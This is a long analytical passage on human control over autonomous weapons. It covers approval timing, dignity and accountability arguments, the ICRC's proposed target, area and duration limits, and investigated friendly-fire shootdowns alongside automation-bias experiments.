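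An officer who approves a strike on a bunker in the morning can reasonably rely on that approval at midday. Approval to attack a launcher lasts for minutes. Approval to attack a fighter in the street is doubtful after half a minute, so even the weapon's flight time is a problem.

The delay that matters is the time since someone last looked at the target while still able to stop the attack. An officer who approved a strike on the launcher six hours ago but has watched it through a drone's camera ever since has more current information than one who approves the shot at the last second from a six-hour-old photograph. A rule requiring a decision at each engagement would therefore achieve little unless it also required a fresh look at the target. Article 36's version of control covers this because it includes timely judgement and, for weapons that operate over a longer period, some means of stopping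 them.

Changes far from the target can affect whether a strike is proportionate. Heyns points out that a target's value changes constantly during a conflict, and proportionality weighs that value against civilian harm. A bridge that an enemy brigade needs at noon may be worth little at two o'clock, once the brigade has crossed. Striking it may then be disproportionate, even if civilian traffic is no heavier than before. A computer timing the strike wouldn't detect this change, and a person firing the weapon would know about it only if headquarters told them.

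In missile defence the delay is usually harmless, because a missile that the crew has correctly identified as incoming will still be incoming ten seconds later.

### Killing without considering the victim

The moral argument concerns how someone comes to be killed, even when the killing is lawful. Heyns calls this argument an overriding consideration. Even if autonomous weapons obeyed the law and saved lives on average, letting them decide whom to kill might still be inherently wrong, and it could wrong enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

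Asaro reaches a similar conclusion by comparing killing in war with a court case. He sees due process as the right to question whether a rule fits one's own case and to appeal to human understanding. A program would not provide that right, even if it applied the rules more accurately than a judge. Even if software could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he would want it to advise soldiers rather than decide for them.

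The comparison is imperfect, because a soldier under lawful attack gets no hearing from anyone, but a human attacker may show mercy. Human Rights Watch argues that empathy can restrain killing, but only if people control "whom to target and when to fire". Docherty objects to weapons that represent people by data such as weight, heat or sound. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) argues that routine and technical procedure also wear down the moral restraint of those who do the killing.

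The usual reply to the dignity argument is that people using ordinary weapons consider their victims no more closely. A gun crew firing at a map reference 20 km away doesn't know who is there, and neither does a pilot who holds down the release button above solid cloud while a computer times the drop. If dignity requires somebody to consider each victim individually, it rules out most long-range warfare. Sharkey (2018) concluded that autonomous weapons are not unique in compromising dignity and that critics should not rely on the dignity argument alone.

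This reply seems decisive as a defence of automated timing over a few seconds, because the victim receives the same consideration whether the pilot or the computer picks the instant. It is less convincing if the permission lasts for an hour. A man whom an officer approved as a target at noon may have thrown down his rifle by 12:30, and someone watching could see that and spare him.

The reply is weaker still for automated target selection. Somebody chose the gun crew's target, thought about who was likely to be there and accepted that they might die. When a weapon searches a district for anyone who matches a profile, nobody has thought about the people at the spot where it fires, because nobody knew it would fire there. An artillery commander who shells a wood on the small chance that enemy soldiers are inside has given those soldiers hardly any more thought, so anyone who takes the dignity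 argument seriously should object to such shelling too.

Heyns objects that delegating the decision "precludes a moment of deliberation in those cases where it may be feasible". The qualification matters for missile defence, because a crew with eleven seconds has no time to deliberate, whether or not the decision is delegated.

Asaro's standard is harder to apply when a crewed aircraft attacks at high speed. Approval in a few seconds fails his test of deliberation almost as badly as automatic fire does. He answers that it is irresponsible to design systems that force people to decide in such conditions. This is a good criticism of a designer who provides poor displays or too few operators. But in air defence the attacker largely determines how much time the operators have, and the ship's designers can add only a limited amount.

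### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the accountability argument its best-known form in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*. Sparrow's premise is that a just war requires someone who can fairly bear responsibility for each wrongful death. He imagines an aircraft, directed by advanced AI that learns from experience, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Then he considers who might be to blame:

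- The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limitations, and they couldn't predict what it would learn.
- The commander ordered its use but didn't choose those victims and couldn't control the choice.
- The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing.

Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for an officer to control fully but is not a responsible adult. He concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed, and that using such a weapon is therefore unethical.

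The size of this *responsibility gap* depends on how well people can predict what the weapon will do. Automated timing creates hardly any gap. If a computer shoots down an airliner that an officer had approved as a target, investigators can ask why the officer approved it and who supplied the false identification. In Phalanx's automatic mode, the gun follows criteria that a commander can learn in advance, so a commander who knowingly leaves it on beneath an air route is reckless in the ordinary sense. The gap is widest for Sparrow's example, a weapon that learns to attack things its users never expected.

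That example also poses a legal problem. Military commanders are liable for a subordinate's crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch argues that this doctrine won't work if the commander could neither foresee nor stop what a machine did. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) calls it "arguably unjust" to hold people liable for a system beyond their control. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the UN talks in March that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control.

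Law and military procedure can narrow the gap in responsibility without requiring a human decision at every shot. Human Rights Watch would make it a crime to use a weapon without meaningful control, whatever the weapon then did. Heyns suggested that armed forces could name the responsible person in advance, and could record and review every lethal use. Sparrow could object that naming someone in advance only ensures that there is someone to punish, who may have done nothing wrong. This objection is weaker if that person understood the risk and was free to refuse to use the weapon.

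Requiring approval for every shot can make accountability worse. An operator with only a few seconds can hardly check the computer's identification of the target, but still officially makes the decision. Asaro accepts that people who decide under such pressure are less responsible for the result. Investigators might blame them anyway and pay less attention to whoever wrote the software or reduced the size of the crew.

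### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of control that doesn't require a decision at every shot. Their article, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapts a theory of free will in which people control an action if it responds to reasons and is properly their own. For a machine, this becomes two conditions:

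- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who is able to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking means roughly that if the facts change in a way that gives those people a reason to hold fire, the weapon holds fire. Aircraft B turned for home, and a system tracks that reason to spare it only if its conditions for firing include "still approaching". The officer made a specific decision about B either way, so a human decision alone doesn't guarantee tracking.

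Tracing deals with Sparrow's problem by making responsibility a design requirement. An army may not build a system whose parts different people understand separately, then discover after an accident that nobody understood the whole. Formal authority isn't enough either, so an operator who doesn't know how the software classifies aircraft can't be the person to whom the outcome traces back, though a better-informed commander might be.

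Whether a weapon tracks its commander's reasons can depend on where it is used. A gun that fires at anything fast and low tracks them well in an empty sea, where only missiles fit that description, but it may not near an airport, where aircraft could fit it too.

The theory doesn't settle how much tracking is enough. No weapon responds to every relevant reason, and people in the chain may have conflicting reasons, such as a commander who wants a bridge destroyed by dusk and a lawyer who wants it cleared of people first. In a town, the relevant reasons include surrender, injury and the presence of a family hiding in a cellar. Under the theory, a weapon used in a simple setting doesn't need approval for each shot, but in a town the theory may be at least as hard to satisfy as Asaro's rule.

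### People in a street, missiles over the sea

The demand for a human decision each time is strongest when the target is a person, especially in a crowded place. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on their conduct and intentions. Asaro cites guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that civilians lose their protection by joining in the fighting only if their act is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly, and is designed to support one side against the other. A sensor can detect a rifle but not its owner's purpose. Heyns gives the example of a weapon having to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes.

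When the targets are people, groups that speak of "control over attacks" end up close to Asaro's rule. Moyes (2019), in *Autonomy in weapons systems*, supports a ban on all systems that use sensors to identify people as targets, and Docherty would ban weapons that select and engage people even if they were under meaningful human control. The ICRC (2026) also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit other kinds. Under such a ban, only a person could pick out another person as a target. These groups have not yet persuaded negotiators at the UN talks. Stop Killer Robots complains in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that the draft text doesn't address autonomous weapons that target people.

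There is also often time for a human decision in these cases, because people move slowly. Heyns describes robot sentries in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea that detect people with infrared sensors. Operators control the sentries, which also have an automatic mode. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s needs about 11 minutes to cover a kilometre, which gives an operator time to look, call out a warning and ask for advice. Few civilians enter the zone, which limits the risk of using the automatic mode, but one of them could be a defector with raised hands, whose body heat looks like anyone else's. In some cases, such as an ambush at close range, a soldier has no more time to decide than a ship's crew.

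The demand for human judgement at each engagement is weakest when the target is an uncrewed missile over open sea. The missile carries nobody whose dignity is at stake, it can't surrender, and its status won't change before the interceptor arrives. If no other ships or aircraft are near, there may be no risk to civilians to weigh, and the commander who switched on the automatic mode can answer for the result.

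The main reason to involve a person is the risk that a track identified as a missile is an airliner or a friendly aircraft. That risk is greatest for slower tracks, which also leave more time to decide. With the figures from the earlier missile example, an operator has about 69 seconds for a target flying at an airliner's speed of 250 m/s, compared with 11 seconds for a missile at 900 m/s. A navy could therefore require a human decision for every track slow enough to be an airliner and let the computer fire at faster tracks, although a friendly fighter at full speed would still be in danger.

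## The case for restricting targets, area, duration and number of engagements

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that bans certain autonomous weapons and limits the rest. It would let machines choose some targets under strict conditions. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states explicitly that the ICRC does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons.

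Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that support for it is growing, but governments still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading the push for binding rules in November 2026. These countries may not support every limit the ICRC proposes.

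### One judgement for every possible strike

Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon doesn't know which object will set it off, or exactly when and where. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) bases nearly every limit on this uncertainty. The user has to make sure beforehand that any strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is on.

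The argument depends on how large one attack can be. The ICRC counts each target that a weapon selects and engages as a separate attack, but says that all these attacks begin when a person activates the weapon. It compares this to the 1996 rules on landmines, several of which apply as soon as a soldier lays the mine. So if a gun in automatic mode shoots down six missiles, the officer who switched it on has launched six attacks, and one judgement made in advance has to be right about all six. The campaign group Article 36 would want a new judgement for each raid.

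One judgement can cover everything only if few things can go wrong. A rough formula shows how the limits help:

expected wrong strikes = λ × *A* × *T* × *p*

Here λ is the number of civilian vehicles that enter each square kilometre per hour, *A* is the area in square kilometres, *T* is the number of hours the weapon is on, and *p* is the chance that any one of those vehicles triggers a strike. Suppose λ is 2 and *p* is one in a thousand. A weapon that searches 10 km² for an hour will make an average of 0.02 wrong strikes per mission, or one every 50 missions. If it searches 100 km² for a day, the average rises to 4.8 per mission.

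Limits on area and duration reduce *A* and *T*. Restricting the kinds of target should reduce *p*, and keeping the weapon away from civilians, which the ICRC also wants, reduces λ. Unlike these limits, a cap on the number of engagements still helps when the estimates are badly wrong, because a weapon permitted two engagements can make at most two mistaken ones.

The ICRC proposes no figures for any of these limits, although treaties can include them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts munitions with fewer than ten explosive submunitions from its ban if each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and meets other conditions. Maximum times and areas would be harder to agree on, since an hour over open sea carries much less risk than an hour over a motorway.

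The ICRC also wants users to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off, to the maximum extent feasible. If they can't, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself. A weapon's speed doesn't justify removing the chance for a person to intervene. If an attacker could feasibly use another weapon that gives a person time to prevent civilian harm, the existing duty to take precautions may require using it. This matters more for a drone strike than for missile defence, where a slower weapon would usually miss the missile.

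### The two bans

The first ban would cover weapons whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The user needs to know how the sensors work, how they might fail, and the *target profile*, which is the pattern of shape, heat, speed or radar echo that triggers a strike. The ICRC says using a weapon without this knowledge is "tantamount to blind firing". Its clearest examples are software that changes how it works after activation, and swarms that develop behaviour nobody programmed.

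The ban could reach much further, because the ICRC also lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to have unpredictable effects. One example is a missile seeker whose image-recognition software no longer changes after training. Testers can measure its error rate, but nobody may be able to explain why it once mistook a bus for a rocket launcher. The ban covers most modern image recognition if users must be able to explain every output, but a thoroughly tested seeker might pass if they only need to understand the weapon well enough to limit its effects. The milder reading fits the ICRC's legal argument better, because humanitarian law requires attackers to limit the effects of an attack, and they can do that without explaining every error.

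The second ban would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to that of the ban on anti-personnel mines. It also proposes prohibiting any target profile that represents a person.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes critics who hold that no autonomous weapon can satisfy the rule of distinction. The ICRC claims more narrowly that people are much harder to classify than objects. A sensor may not be able to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it. Even governments disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium take it as surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a wish to negotiate. A civilian who steals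 weapons from a base to sell them keeps legal protection from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts.

This problem grows with scale, because a swarm that can't recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors. The ICRC warns that this could break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared. It also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire such weapons. Its ethical objections are similar to the dignity argument in the previous section, but the legal argument doesn't depend on them.

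### "Military by nature"

Under humanitarian law, an object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The contribution can come from the object's nature, location, purpose or use. A tank contributes by its nature. A hill can contribute by its location, a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross by its purpose, and a hotel that houses soldiers by its use.

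The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting *military objectives by nature*, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, because other military objectives can become civilian again without looking any different. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike.

Suppose an officer sees a bus carrying soldiers at 10:00 and activates a weapon that searches for buses of that model. At 10:30 the soldiers get off, and at 11:00 the bus is taking people to market. It has the same shape, heat and speed as before, so the weapon strikes it. The sensors worked properly and the officer's information was correct at 10:00, but the bus stopped being a military target when the soldiers got off. A tank would still have been a military target at 11:00 because its status doesn't depend on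 who is riding in it.

The category describes an object's legal character, not how easily a sensor can recognise it. The ICRC thinks sensors can usually recognise objects in the category, since a merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of a military submarine. The P-8 patrol aircraft is an exception because it is based on an airliner. The ICRC accepts that restricting the targets isn't enough, and says that activating a weapon against troop carriers would be indiscriminate where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

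A strike on a tank can still be unlawful, for example if its crew has abandoned it so far from the fighting that destroying it would achieve nothing. The limit on targets covers the bus, but limits on place and time are needed for cases like the earlier one of a tank beside an occupied farmhouse.

### Missile defence, crewed aircraft and computed bomb release

Phalanx on a warship in the open sea fits the ICRC's limits well, at least against missiles, which are military by nature. The ICRC cites supervised close-in weapons like it as evidence that armed forces already accept such limits.

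The ICRC's proposed limits are harder to apply to the defence of a town. It would confine autonomous weapons to situations where civilians and civilian objects are not present, with no exception for defences that protect civilians. Read literally, this would allow an automatic gun to protect sailors but not townspeople. Drafters could avoid this result by counting civilians as present only if the interception itself might harm them, including through falling debris. The restriction would not cover Iron Dome as usually described, because a person gives the command for each launch.

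Crewed aircraft are the most awkward case. The ICRC lists fighter jets among objects that are military by nature, so a system could target one if it met the other limits. As in Article 36's scheme, the ban on targeting people wouldn't protect the pilot. In an earlier position paper, the ICRC (2021) acknowledged that ethical concerns could extend to inhabited targets such as military aircraft, but its proposed treaty wording does not extend the ban to them.

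An airliner that strays into the area would be a civilian object, so for anti-aircraft fire, restricting where the weapon is used matters more than restricting its targets.

Bombs released by a computer are outside the proposal because the pilot has already chosen the target. The ICRC excludes weapons that automate only functions such as navigation or "locking on" to pre-defined targets. It doesn't mention computed release, but the same reasoning applies. These bombs are still subject to the ordinary law of attack.

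The ICRC therefore draws the line close to where the Pentagon does. In the earlier example, it would call the weapon autonomous when the officer sets only criteria, but not when the officer names aircraft A and B. Its definition also doesn't cover the earlier six-hour permission to strike a bridge, although that permission leaves the officer with the same ignorance that worries the ICRC about autonomous weapons. A treaty with this definition would need a separate limit on how long an approval lasts.

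### Objections from governments and armed forces

Some governments say existing law is sufficient. Bruun and colleagues report that these states wanted the UN talks to clarify how the law applies instead of moving towards a new instrument. Jurist reports that at the November 2026 conference, Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia also reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" in the negotiating mandate (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

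The ICRC agrees that existing law is strict, and thinks a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead to many of its proposed limits. But governments disagree about what the law requires, and a treaty would give commanders and manufacturers a common standard. This is a good reason to write down limits already implicit in the law, but a weaker reason for the target limit, because existing law can allow an attack on the bus while soldiers are aboard. The ICRC has to defend that limit as a new rule, and it says that some of its proposals go beyond current law.

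Armed forces can also object that the target limit is too rigid. Suppose an enemy carries its rocket launchers on ordinary pickup trucks across an empty desert. A pickup becomes a military objective only through its use, so under the limit an autonomous weapon couldn't select one even if there were no civilians within 50 km. It could select a regular army's tanks in the same desert. An enemy might then move more of its weapons onto civilian trucks, which would endanger ordinary drivers.

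The rule would still let an army attack the pickups with weapons whose targets a person selects. The army would lose the most where jamming has cut the radio link, which is also where the American case for autonomous weapons is strongest. A treaty could allow an exception for areas that people have reliably cleared of civilians, but commanders would have to judge whether an area was clear, and an error could put a family's pickup in the weapon's path.

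Present practice supports the ICRC's case, but it may not last. Sari (2026) agrees that armed forces have so far used these systems mainly against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and military aircraft, but expects AI to widen the range of targets and settings. Past restraint may partly reflect what older sensors could recognise. If so, limiting targets to such objects has constrained armed forces little until now and will constrain them more as the technology improves, which for the ICRC is a reason to agree on the limit soon.

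Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted the UN talks to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because a broader definition might include guided missiles. The concern is reasonable, since the ICRC's definition clearly excludes a missile that locks on before launch but is less clear about one that finds its target afterwards. If a pilot fires such a missile at a particular aircraft, the sensible reading is that the pilot selected the target.

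### Objections from supporters of a stricter rule

Asaro's principle that nobody should die without a considered human decision implies that limits on area, time and targets are not enough, because an autonomous weapon can satisfy them all and still kill people whom nobody decided to kill. The ICRC's proposal would bar such a weapon from selecting a single sentry as a target but allow it to select a warship with 200 sailors aboard.

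The legal reply is that a warship's status is more stable and easier to recognise than a sentry's. This justifies different rules for the two if the aim is to prevent unlawful attacks. It doesn't answer the objection that nobody should be killed without a human decision about them, because sailors have as much dignity as a sentry. To meet that objection, a treaty would have to require a human decision for crewed targets and allow automatic selection only for missiles and other uncrewed objects. Navies might accept this for ships, which are slow, but would find it harder to accept for fast jets, which a ship's crew may have to engage during a missile raid.

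Many of these limits are software settings. Someone could change a drone's search time from one hour to 24, or replace a profile of a tank with one of a person, without changing how the drone looks from outside. The ICRC itself warns that users may modify or misuse such weapons. Article 36 would treat autonomous weapons as systems or processes instead of physical objects, so the rules would at least address how people configure and use a drone. But inspectors would then need access to settings and mission records that armed forces normally keep secret.

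## Whether supervisors can stop a wrong engagement in time

Limits on targets, area and time reduce the number of mistakes a weapon can make, but someone still has to catch the rest. A supervisor with a veto must notice the mistake, decide to act and get an order through before the missile arrives. A person who approves each shot can prevent the mistake by withholding approval, but may be relying on the same bad information as the computer. Both kinds of check failed in five shootdowns that governments have investigated.

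| Shootdown | Who or what fired | Time to decide | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian airliner, by USS Vincennes, 1988 | Captain approved the shot | 3 min 40 s | Crew misread the airliner's identity and height |
| British Tornado, by Patriot, 2003 | Crew fired at what the computer called a missile | About 1 min, or under 10 s | Loose criteria, no friendly reply |
| US F/A-18, by Patriot, 2003 | Computer, after an officer readied the launchers | No public figure | False missile track, ambiguous order |
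| Ukrainian airliner, by an Iranian crew, 2020 | Operator, without permission | Under 1 min | Launcher's bearings wrong, failed message |
| US F/A-18, by USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain approved the shot | No public figure | Faulty identification and data links |

### Patriot in Iraq

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado bomber that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

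The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The battery's computer used criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft didn't answer the battery's friend-or-foe query, probably because its equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted type of query, but nobody had loaded the codes for it.

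The crew also had little outside help because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone.

The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army handled human performance in the system, estimates less than 10 seconds. The two estimates may be measured from different moments, such as the track's first appearance and the point at which the crew had to commit. The crew could call the next battery in a minute but not in ten seconds.

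The board thought the computer would have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed, so a short wait would probably have saved the aircraft. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

In the British account, the crew launched the missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, nevertheless described Patriot's operating protocol in that war as "largely automatic". The Tornado case is poor evidence for choosing between a veto and approval, because a person took the last step but seems to have added very little to the computer's judgement.

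The loss of the F/A-18 in early April is a clearer failure of supervision. Hawley traces it to radar interference, which produced a false track that the computer took for a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to be readied. He meant only that they should be prepared, but the order was ambiguous, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the predicted meeting point, it switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18, killing the pilot.

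An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted. The director formally had two chances to stop the engagement, one before launch and one after, but missed the first because the director had either not known or forgotten that readying a launcher would fire it. The second lasted only as long as the missile's flight.

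The error rate for the two mistakes depends on whether they are divided by engagements or by friendly flights. American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there was one mistake per 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board counted only nine engagements of enemy missiles, so friendly flights outnumbered them by more than 4,000 to one. When friendly aircraft are that much more common, a computer that almost never misclassifies an aircraft as a missile can still fire a large share of its shots at the wrong targets.

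Neither figure measures how good the supervisors were. Accident inquiries can show how supervision fails, but not how often, because they don't include a count of the false tracks that crews noticed and rejected.

#### Training for the wrong minute

The Army's investigators blamed preparation as much as equipment. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills in following other air traffic had "atrophied". According to Hawley's 2007 review, the Army board criticised "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

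Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. He thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode. If so, whether a weapon belongs in the Pentagon's operator-supervised category depends partly on its crew, and poor training could remove it from that category without any change to its software.

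After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its training and taught crews how to question the computer's classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses had not become much longer, and that the Army still moved crew members out of their jobs before they became proficient.

### When a person approved the shot

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of operators' role in air-defence targeting, discusses the Patriot losses alongside several airliner shootdowns. Two of the shootdowns are relevant here because a person decided to fire.

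On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's captain approved the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the airliner. The US Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

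The ship's Aegis combat system had correct data showing the airliner climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them and speeding up. An operator had also linked the airliner to a military identification code, which probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. Someone warned that the track might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. The inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read their displays.

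Automatic fire might have done better or worse, depending on the firing criteria. The system would not have fired on the airliner if the rule required the target to be descending, but it would have killed the same people sooner if the rule covered any unidentified aircraft closing on the ship. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides had judged the same aircraft harmless, so the available information did allow a correct human decision.

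Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International flight 752 on 8 January 2020, minutes after it left Tehran with 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to Iran's aviation investigators, a missile crew had moved its launcher and failed to realign it with north, leaving its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. As a result, the departing airliner appeared to the operator to be flying towards the city.

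The operator tried to report the target, but the message never reached the coordination centre. The crew's rules required higher approval to fire, and the lack of a reply did not count as approval. The operator fired anyway, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and fired a second missile when it kept flying. Nothing in the launcher physically prevented the operator from firing without approval.

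Iran was investigating its own forces, so its findings should be treated with caution. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, had its own forensic team examine the evidence it had. The team found no sign that the attack was premeditated, but it put much more of the blame than Iran had on senior officials, who had left the airspace open to airliners while their missile crews were on high alert.

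#### USS Gettysburg

The most recent of the five cases involved both approval and a veto. On the night of 21 December 2024, by Greenwich time, the cruiser Gettysburg fired on American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the events from the Navy's investigation. The ship fired two missiles within about a minute. The first jet's crew of two ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

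The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles like those Houthi forces had been firing from Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists repeated failures in systems that could have corrected the mistake, including the friend-or-foe equipment and Link 16, the data network on which aircraft report their positions. The operators on duty did not know that the friend-or-foe equipment was failing. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.

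The captain approved the engagement. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, investigators called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the rest of its group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes.

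The strike group's staff could veto the captain's actions. Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains this system of "command by negation" in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. A subordinate commander may act without asking, but the admiral or the battle watch captain follows events and can overrule the action with a word.

That night a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Even a very fast veto would probably have come too late for the first jet, but it might have prevented the shot at a second jet about a minute later. The second jet survived only because the missile missed.

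Eyer adds that one of the cruiser's operators had identified the jet from its radar signals and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer. By Eyer's account, someone on the carrier also announced over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough. Eyer wrote before the Navy published its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so these details are less certain than the official ones, though they fit the official complaint about a lack of forceful backup. If they are right, at least two people had correctly identified the jet, but their reports never reached the captain in a form that changed the decision.

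#### Losses in the 2026 Iran war

The war with Iran has brought more friendly-fire losses, but so far little is public about who decided what. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the American command for the region, confirms that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15Es in March during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the full explanation was still not public by late September, and that analysts studying images thought a Kuwaiti fighter had hit at least one of the jets. If so, a pilot may have fired at it rather than a missile battery.

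On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes a preliminary military finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The loss suggests that misidentification remains a serious problem with modern equipment. Until investigators publish the weapon modes and the sequence of decisions, it isn't evidence for or against either form of supervision.

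### What experiments have measured

Laboratory studies can provide the error rates that accidents lack. In one of the oldest, *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked servicemen to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and report the rare double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did no better after that.

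In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 24 volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while also supervising a computer that monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught only 33% of the missed faults when the computer's reliability stayed constant, compared with 82% when it kept changing. In a further experiment, people whose only task was monitoring caught nearly all the faults the computer missed.

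Navies want to buy automatic defences that behave steadily for months, but these are also the systems people supervise worst. This suggests that giving one person the sole job of watching the automatic mode would be a cheap improvement.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured two errors that correspond roughly to the two designs. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. All of them had gauges that they knew were always right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students with the aid noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

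The first error resembles a supervisor letting a bad automatic engagement go ahead because no alarm has sounded, and the second resembles an officer approving a bad recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can therefore lead to both. The experiment provides no basis for ranking the two errors, because the situations that produced them weren't equally difficult.

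A smaller study by Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper (2002) did compare the designs directly. Twelve people controlled up to four simulated drones searching for targets. The computer acted only with the operator's consent in one condition and unless the operator objected in another, while in a third the operator did everything by hand. Requiring consent had some clear advantages over both alternatives. Twelve people are too few for a firm conclusion, and controlling four drones is less demanding than stopping a missile raid, but the result favours requiring approval when there is time for it.

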